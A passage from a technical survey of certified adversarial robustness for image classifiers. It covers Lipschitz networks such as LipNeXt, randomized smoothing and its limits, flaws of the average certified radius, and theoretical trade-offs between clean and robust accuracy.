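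Brau and colleagues sort the ways of imposing the limit into three groups. Methods in the first group add a penalty to the training loss that pulls each weight matrix close to orthogonality but doesn't guarantee that it is exactly orthogonal. Methods in the second compute each weight matrix from unconstrained numbers, using a formula whose result always meets the limit. For instance, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. Methods in the third keep ordinary weight matrices but change the training step to move from one orthogonal matrix to another.

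Even when L is tight, the certificate can be loose for some images. The formula assumes that the lead could fall at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. If the scores change more slowly around a particular image, the boundary is farther away than the certified radius. An image can be robust at 108/255 (about 0.424) but have a certified radius of only 0.283.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson introduced a Lipschitz architecture in *LipNeXt* (January 2026) and trained it with up to two billion parameters. The earlier ImageNet models in their comparison have between 51 and 86 million.

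LipNeXt's training moves directly between orthogonal matrices. An exact step requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, so LipNeXt uses only the first few terms of the exponential's series. This is accurate enough because large networks train with small steps. The errors still add up, so at the end of each pass through the training data, the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

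LipNeXt also has no convolutions, the layers that usually combine neighbouring pixels in image networks. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, split between left, right, up and down, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

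The main results, with the gap worked out for each, are:

| LipNeXt model | Radius | Clean | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 million parameters | 36/255 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 million parameters | 108/255 | 81.5% | 45.9% | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% | 41.7 |
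| CIFAR-10, 512 million, extra generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, extra generated images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9 |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for a small radius | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8 |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for a large radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6 |

The two ImageNet rows are separately trained models. Preparing for the larger radius cost 16 points of clean accuracy.

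On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images to the training set raised both figures. An older network, AOL, has only 71.6% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 49.0%, higher than that of either LipNeXt model trained without generated images. At 36/255 the order reverses, with 64.0% certified accuracy for AOL and 73.2% for the larger of those two models. A model with higher clean accuracy can therefore have higher certified accuracy at one radius and lower at another.

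Hu and colleagues also trained models of different depths on 400 of the ImageNet classes. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 128 layers raised clean accuracy from 30.7% to 47.5%, but certified accuracy at radius 1 rose only from 22.4% to 26.8%. The gap grew from 8.3 to 20.7 points even though the deeper model has more certified images. They do not report accuracy under attack, so their results don't show how much of each gap is boundary error and how much is slack.

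Later work in 2026 has looked at how to choose L. The choice matters in training because the usual loss rewards large leads, and a network with a low L can only produce a large lead if its decision boundary is far from the image. A July method from Chiron and colleagues adjusts L after each pass through the training data until the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have smaller images than ImageNet. In their October tutorial, Brau and colleagues note that standard attention layers, which most leading image and language models use, have no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

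These certificates also depend on correct software. A common method for estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flaws in the published code for the GloRo method led it to certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. They add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the process.

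### Certificates from a vote under noise

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of a network's layers. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and takes a vote. Formally, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return for x plus Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value with standard deviation σ.

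Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can move before the vote can change. If the top class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. A separate upper bound on the runner-up's probability can give a slightly larger radius, but the usual procedure assumes that all the remaining votes go to the runner-up.

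The proof asks which base classifier would lose votes fastest as the image moves. Among all classifiers that give the top class a share p at x, the worst has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. For that classifier, an alteration of length δ reduces the top class's share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ )

In the example, the share falls from 99% to about 91% at a distance of 0.5 and about 63% at a distance of 1. It reaches 50% at 1.16, where the vote can flip. No other base classifier with the same share at x loses votes faster.

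The bound is exact when f is linear. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares at x alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any longer change to the input, some base classifier has the same shares at x but a different winning class after the change. If a particular neural network is far from this worst case, its smoothed classifier can be robust well beyond R, and the difference adds to the proof slack.

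Salman, Yang and colleagues derive the same radius from a Lipschitz limit in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a given class under noise. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any classifier f, so noise provides the kind of limit that LipNeXt gets from its layers. In the example, the constant is 2 and Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has to fall from 2.326 to 0 before the class loses its majority, so the image has to move by at least 2.326/2, or about 1.16.

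### What the sampling adds

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. In Cohen and colleagues' version, the base classifier first labels 100 noisy copies of the image, and the most common label becomes the candidate answer. The classifier then labels 100,000 new noisy copies. The procedure uses the number of new labels that match the candidate to compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, and puts this bound into the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

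The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for each image. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this allows up to ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues consider even this error rate unacceptable in security-critical uses.

Sampling also makes the radius smaller. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound on p is about 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.15 instead of 1.16. With 990 of 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.99. The number of copies also caps the radius, even for a model that gives every input the same label. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ.

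In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Researchers therefore usually certify a small sample of the test set, which adds statistical error to the reported accuracies.

### How the noise level trades accuracy for radius

With more noise, the same vote share certifies a larger radius, but images become harder to recognise. To certify a radius of 1, an image needs a vote share of 84.1% at σ = 1, 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 99.997% at σ = 0.25. A sample of 100,000 is too small to confirm a share as high as 99.997%, so at that sample size every model smoothed with σ = 0.25 has zero certified accuracy at radius 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 hides much of the picture. The base classifier has to learn to classify images despite the noise, usually by training on noisy images.

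Cohen and colleagues smoothed ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at three noise levels, each of which gave the best certified accuracy at a different radius. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 57% and certified accuracy at radius 1 was 37%. At σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by about 8/255 each.

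Better training can improve certified accuracy without more noise. Salman and colleagues trained the same architecture on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%, while clean accuracy fell from 67% to 65%, so the gap halved from 18 to 9 points. Because the certification procedure was unchanged, the gain in certified accuracy came from more consistent predictions under noise.

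### Which model's clean accuracy?

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier may be as fragile as any ordinary network. This matters most for methods that start from an existing, highly accurate model. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) placed a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. The diffusion model cleans up each noisy copy in a single pass, and the classifier then labels the result. Neither network needed retraining.

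The gap at each radius depends heavily on which model supplies the clean accuracy:

| Radius | Clean, smoothed model | Certified | Gap from smoothed model | Gap from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 11.7 | 17.5 |
| 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 22.8 | 34.3 |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 30.5 | 59.1 |

The figures for the smoothed models come from 1,000 test images. Only the gap measured from the smoothed model's clean accuracy can be split into boundary error and proof slack, because clean and certified accuracy then describe the same classifier. The difference between the last two columns, from 5.8 points at radius 0.5 to 28.6 at radius 2, is the clean accuracy lost to smoothing. That loss matters to anyone choosing between the two models, but it does not measure how fragile either one is. It would be wrong to describe the original network as 88.6% accurate and 71.1% certified,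 because the certified figure applies only to the smoothed model. Carlini and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy left under attack at a radius of 0.5.

Two follow-ups in 2025 worked on the denoising step. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observed that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, so the denoised images differ from the ones the classifier trained on. They searched for the noise that made this mismatch worst and trained the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet, one smoothed model has 79% clean accuracy and 74%, 64% and 56% certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are gaps of 5, 15 and 23 points. At radius 2 their best figures are 68% clean and 40% certified. They certified only 100 images, so the 74% has a margin of error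 of about nine points either way, too wide to establish an improvement over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured with a larger classifier. When both methods used the same classifier, the new training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by six points over the earlier training on random noise.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, instead use the original image to guide the diffusion model over many steps, within a fixed total amount of noise. They also reran the 2022 method at high noise levels on 250 images. The 2022 method's clean accuracy fell from 69.6% at σ = 1 to 46.8% at σ = 2, and its certified accuracy at radius zero fell from 62.0% to 26.8%.

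At radius zero the input is unchanged, so true robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and the whole gap, 20 points at σ = 2, must be slack in the certificate. The likely cause is the voting rule. A class can win with 40% of the vote if every other class has less, but the standard certificate requires more than half. With 1,000 classes and heavy noise, the winning class lacks a majority on many images.

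The results at radius 1 on ImageNet also include LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues used for comparison:

| Model | Type | Clean | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | Lipschitz layers | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 |
| LipNeXt | Lipschitz layers | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Smoothing with diffusion | 77.1% | 54.3% | 22.8 |
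| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Smoothing with diffusion | 79% | 64% | 15 |

LiResNet has by far the smallest gap and also the lowest certified accuracy. Across the first four rows, the gap grows as certified accuracy rises. The smoothed models have much higher clean and certified accuracy, but each certificate takes thousands of network runs, and the diffusion-based ones also rely on models trained with extra data. A LipNeXt certificate takes one run and has no sampling error.

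### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

An ℓ∞ change of size ε can move all d pixel values by ε, which gives it an ℓ2 length of ε√d. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of about 4.6/255. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same ℓ2 radius covers only about 0.66/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit pixel value.

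Certifying the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 in this way would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise level σ would have to be about 1.6, which is more than the full range of pixel values. In tests by Shpilevskiy and colleagues, the 2022 diffusion method had only 38.4% certified accuracy at radius zero when σ was 1.5.

Three papers from 2020 conclude that changing the kind of noise cannot help much if the certificate uses only the vote shares. Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise distribution that works for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows with ε√d on nearly all pixels. Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently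 from the same distribution for every pixel value. For a broad class of such distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, a rate that Gaussian noise already achieves. Yang, Duan and colleagues reached a similar limit with a different method in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*.

Higher resolution can offset part of this. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images of the same scene remain recognisable under more noise. If each pixel becomes a four-by-four block, √d quadruples, but averaging over each block cuts the noise to a quarter. The offset is complete only when the extra pixels repeat the same content, but real photographs also contain fine detail that noise destroys.

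These theorems limit what vote shares can prove. A smoothed classifier may still be robust to ℓ∞ changes that its vote shares cannot certify.

### Why the average certified radius is a poor score

Papers on smoothing often summarise a model by its average certified radius. This is the mean of the certified radii over all test images, counting zero for any image that the model gets wrong or does not certify. Hedayatnia and colleagues, for example, use it to compare training methods and report a value of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1.

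Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can score arbitrarily high on this measure. A classifier that always predicts the same digit is right on about a tenth of MNIST images and gets unanimous votes at any noise level. With the 10,000 samples that Hedayatnia and colleagues used, each correctly classified image has a certified radius of 3.20σ. At σ = 10, the average over all images is about 3.2, higher than 2.886.

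Comparing models only at the same σ prevents this trick, but the average radius still gives more weight to easy images. When an image's vote share rises from 99% to 99.9%, its radius grows by 0.76σ. A rise from 50% to 75% adds only 0.67σ, even though it gives a certificate to an image that had none. Sun and colleagues found that training methods that raised the average consistently made models less robust on hard images. Taking more samples also raises the average without any change to the model, since the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify grows from 3.20σ with 10,000 samples to 3.81σ with 100,000.

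The average also combines all radii into one number, so it cannot give the gap at any particular radius. A model that certifies every image at a radius of exactly 0.5 and one that certifies half of them at exactly 1 and the rest at 0 both have an average radius of 0.5. At a radius of 0.4 their certified accuracies are 100% and 50%, and at 0.8 they are 0% and 50%.

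## When accuracy and robustness conflict in theory

The size of the gap between clean and certified accuracy depends on the network and the proof method, but part of the gap may be unavoidable because of the data. There are three possible reasons why a model does not achieve high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy together. There may be no classifier for the task that is both accurate and robust. Such a classifier may exist but be hard to learn from the available data. Or the network may already be accurate and robust, but no practical method can certify it. Only the third produces proof slack. The first two both produce boundary error, so a large boundary error could come from either.

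### A task where the most accurate classifier is fragile

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task where very high clean accuracy rules out robustness, even with unlimited training data. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of inputs and −y in the rest. Each input also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

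Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the average has the same sign as the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every feature. The mean of the average then moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and its sign is correct only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. The accuracy of each classifier depends on the radius as follows:

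| ℓ∞ radius | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.72% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At a radius of 0.01, the average is still the better classifier, with or without an attack. The conflict begins at a radius of about 0.014, where the average's accuracy under attack falls below 95%.

Both classifiers are linear, so a linear bound like CROWN's gives the exact minimum margin, and certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy. At radius 0.06, the averaging classifier's certified accuracy is 99.7 points below its clean accuracy, and the entire gap is boundary error.

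Combining the features does not resolve the conflict. The most accurate rule, which weights each feature by the evidence it provides about the label, has 99.95% clean accuracy but only about 0.5% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is correct 95% of the time and the radius is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean error of δ, linear or not, has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

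The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature is +1 but whose weak features follow the distribution for label −1. In clean data, these make up 5% of the inputs labelled −1. The attack turns 95% of the inputs labelled +1 into inputs with the same distribution, so no classifier can tell the two groups apart. A classifier that answers +1 for both groups gets 95% of the attacked +1 inputs right and 5% of the clean −1 inputs wrong, a ratio of 19 to 1.

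The strong feature can also be continuous. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) found the best robust classifier for two normally distributed classes. An ℓ∞ attacker can reduce the size of each feature's mean by up to ε. When the features are independent with equal variance, the best robust classifier weights each feature by what is left of its mean and ignores features whose means are smaller than ε in size.

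If the strong feature in the example is normal with mean 2y and variance 1, the most accurate classifier has 99.98% clean accuracy but only 8% robust accuracy at radius 0.06. The most robust classifier uses only the strong feature and has 97.7% clean accuracy and 97.4% robust accuracy. With an ℓ2 attacker, the same classifier is best at every radius, so the conflict in this setting depends on the norm as well as the data.

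*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) proves a related result for a simplified version of the networks used in language models. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers these models' clean accuracy by a fixed amount, except in one special case.

### Classes that are far enough apart

Real images may not have this structure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever inputs with different labels are far enough apart. Suppose any two such inputs are more than 2ε apart, and a classifier gives each point the label of the nearest possible unaltered input. A cat image changed by at most ε is still within ε of the original and more than ε from every unaltered image of another class, so the classifier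 still labels it a cat. This classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% true robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels in each of four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). The theorem applies to any radius below half that distance.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance | Half the distance |
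|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

These distances leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 SVHN training images. Test images were slightly farther from training images of other classes than training images of different classes were from each other.

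Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. The classes in the Tsipras construction overlap because a normal distribution has no outer limit. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) add that robustness makes sense only if small changes leave the correct label unchanged. In the construction, a change of 0.06 gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class, so the most likely true label changes too. By that standard, 0.06 is too large a radius for the task.

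Tsipras and colleagues suggest instead that models sometimes outperform people on benchmarks because they use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a small alteration could change which label is statistically most likely without changing the label a person would give. The disagreement is therefore about whether real images contain many weak but useful features of this kind.

We cannot settle this from the measured distances, because data from the Tsipras construction would pass the same test. Two inputs with different labels differ in 10,000 weak features. Each difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the largest is typically above 5. Even among 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with different labels would be more than 4 apart, far above the 0.12 that the theorem requires at a radius of 0.06. Yet no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy on that task. With so many features,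 samples almost never fall close together, even when the distributions they come from overlap heavily.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution, but they argue that any close images with different labels are too rare to appear in the test sets. Separation guarantees that a perfectly robust classifier exists for a fixed test set, but that classifier could just store the test images and their labels, and it might do badly on new images.

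### Limits set by overlapping classes

When classes touch or overlap, some robust errors are unavoidable. Suppose one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, and another, equally common, between 1 and 2. A cut at 1 gives 100% clean accuracy. At a radius of 0.05, an attacker can push any input within 0.05 of the cut across it, so robust accuracy is 95%. No other classifier has higher robust accuracy, so the cut at 1 is best on both measures. The data make a boundary error of 5 points unavoidable for this classifier, but there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

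Bhagoji and colleagues calculate such limits with optimal transport, the theory of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost. If two inputs from different classes are within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the same point between them. Any classifier gets at least one of them wrong there. For two equally common classes,

lowest possible robust error = (1 − C)/2

where C is the share of each class left over after pairing as many such inputs as possible. In the example, each input between 0.9 and 1 can be paired with the one 0.1 above it. This pairs 10% of each class, so C is 0.9 and the lowest possible error is 5%.

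They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were uninteresting. In the ℓ2 norm, robustly trained networks had higher errors than the bound required, and the gap grew with the radius. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated of the three, so overlap among the sampled images does not explain why training failed at the smallest radius there.

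A bound computed from samples can also miss overlap in the full distribution. In the Tsipras construction, an attacker can erase all the information in the weak features by subtracting 0.03y from each one. The lowest possible robust error at radius 0.06 is therefore 5%, but a bound computed from samples would be zero.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use estimated distributions instead. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can have on unaltered data, given that some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun argue that robustness in effect spreads each input's label over its neighbourhood, which blurs the classes together and raises the Bayes error. They answer the separation argument by pointing out that photographs lose information. In a relabelling study, human annotators gave more than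 one label to over a third of the CIFAR-10 images, although some of that disagreement may come from careless mistakes.

Their clearest case is Moons, a synthetic dataset with two features and a known distribution. Its Bayes error is 8.54%, which limits clean accuracy to 91.46%. They calculate a ceiling of 85.72% for certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. A network with certified training came close to both limits, with 89.66% clean and 84.24% certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they calculate a certified accuracy ceiling of 67.49%, and the best 2023 method they cite reached 62.84%.

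These ceilings are estimates, and the true limit can be higher because the formula measures errors on the blurred data instead of the original data. For example, suppose two classes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and from 1.11 to 2.11. A cut midway between them has 100% robust accuracy at radius 0.05, but the formula gives a ceiling of 99.2%.

Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 figure is that nobody knows the true distribution of the images. Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each training image. Training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, while two neighbourhoods of radius 2/255 can touch only if their centres are within 0.016 of each other. The overlap therefore comes from the probability that the estimate places between the images, not from the small alterations. The CIFAR-10 network from Melis and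 colleagues also keeps 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius. If 67.49% were a true ceiling for that test set, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples on nearly 5% of the test images.

The theoretical limit on accuracy is looser when a model only has to be correct for most alterations of an input, rather than all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives a lower bound on the error in this case, which equals the Bayes error for full robustness at a much smaller radius.

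In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) bound how far robustness moves the decision boundary. They compare the most accurate classifier with the most robust one, allowing classifiers of any shape. For two classes with suitably regular distributions, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart within any bounded region. If the most accurate boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times ε. They contrast this with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers.

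The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues bound the distance between boundaries, not the number of inputs between them. The constant in their bound depends on the data and typically grows with the number of features, so at the usual radii for images the bound could be too loose to rule out a large loss of accuracy. Their guarantee for finite training sets also requires exponentially more training examples as the number of features grows.

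### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

A task can have an excellent robust classifier even when there is too little training data to find it. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, each with a mean of either y or −y and a standard deviation of 5. The learner does not know which features have which sign. A classifier that uses the correct signs as its weights is almost perfectly accurate, even at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5.

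With one labelled example, the learner can multiply the example by its label and use the result as the weights. On a new input, the weighted sum favours the correct label by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But most of each weight is noise. The weights' absolute values add up to about 40,700, so an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can lower the sum by about 20,300, which reduces robust accuracy to almost zero.

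With ten examples, the learner can average out much of the noise. The attacker can then lower the sum by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy rises to about 99.6%. Both classifiers are linear, so the certificates are exact. Increasing the number of examples from one to ten therefore reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy from nearly 100 points to less than half a point.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved the general result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They set the noise level so that one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy with any number of features d. The number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√d. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm can do meaningfully better on average than giving every input the same label, which is right half the time. Bhagoji and colleagues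 later derived the exact minimum error for this problem.

How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the distribution of the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always 1 or −1 and agree with the label slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Its certified accuracy for such changes then equals its clean accuracy. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step gave almost the best known robustness at radius 0.1. Good results on MNIST may therefore not carry over to colour photographs.

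On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified almost all the training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% on clean inputs but only 47% under attack. The network could represent a robust classifier for the training images, but the robustness did not generalise. Yang and colleagues found similar gaps between training and test images. When they added dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the gap in accuracy under attack for one TRADES model shrank from 43 to 26 points. Most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the training images, as accuracy under attack on test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

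Some of the extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into a part for ordinary accuracy and a part for stable predictions, which a learner can check without knowing the correct label. They proved that in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, enough unlabelled data makes robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the difference in performance between a robust model and a standard one.

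A theorem from September 2026 appears to contradict the result of Schmidt and colleagues. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution. Suppose that some classifier in a chosen family makes no robust errors. To get a robust error of at most e with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to

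(V + log(1/δ))/e

where V is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. The same formula applies to ordinary learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026), published a month earlier, also has a requirement that grows linearly with V.

There is no contradiction, because Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. Linear classifiers with 10,000 weights have a VC dimension of 10,000, so the number of examples needed in the worst case for an error of 1% is proportional to 10,000/0.01, or a million. Schmidt and colleagues' task needs one example for clean accuracy and a number proportional to √10,000, or 100, for robust accuracy. Robust accuracy on that task therefore takes many more examples than clean accuracy, but still far fewer than the worst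 case.

The learning method also matters. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains a robust classifier on every subset of the training examples and takes a majority vote. This is impractical as it stands, since m examples have 2ᵐ subsets. The vote is important because earlier work they cite found a very simple family of classifiers for which no method that outputs a single member of the family can learn robustly, however much data it has. Standard adversarial training outputs a single network, so some of its failures could come from the method rather than a shortage of data.

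Robust classifiers can also be computationally hard to learn. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that for some tasks, no efficient algorithm of a broad type can learn one.

### Robust classifiers that can also be certified

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) describes a network that is much more robust than linear programming can certify. Linear programming certified fewer than 10% of the test inputs for this network, which was trained with a different certificate, while semidefinite programming certified 80%. At least 70 percentage points of the gap between clean and certified accuracy under linear programming therefore came from the looseness of the proof method. A typical input caused 75% of the network's hidden neurons to switch between active and inactive, compared with 20% in a network trained for the linear-programming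 certificate.

Because verification is NP-complete, no known method can certify every robust network quickly. But Mangal and colleagues point out that developers can choose which network to train, so they only need one that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. They cite a 2023 proof by Leino that such a function always exists if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart. For this function, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant equals the distance to the decision boundary, so a simple Lipschitz check does not underestimate the function's robustness.

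The three-point problem that defeated interval bounds illustrates this. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other. The function

g(x) = |x| − 1

is positive for the first class and negative for the second. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its value is 1 or −1 at all three points, so the check certifies every radius below 1. The decision boundary is at −1 and 1, exactly one unit from each point.

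The certified radius still depends on how the network computes the function. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of its two linear layers has a spectral norm of √2. The product of the norms is 2, which halves the certified radius from 1 to 0.5. A network that uses the absolute value as its activation has a product of 1 and keeps the full radius.

Mangal and colleagues do not claim that such a function is easy to learn for images. The network has to put the boundary in the right place and also approximate the distance to it. Leino found that for ReLU networks and other piecewise linear models, this takes more capacity than learning a boundary that is robust but that a Lipschitz check cannot certify.

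## Evidence from verifying individual networks

For a particular network, a complete verifier can find out how much of the gap is boundary error, one image at a time. Each correctly classified test image ends up proved robust, broken by a specific adversarial example, or undecided because the verifier ran out of time. Certified accuracy counts the proved images, so

gap = broken share + undecided share

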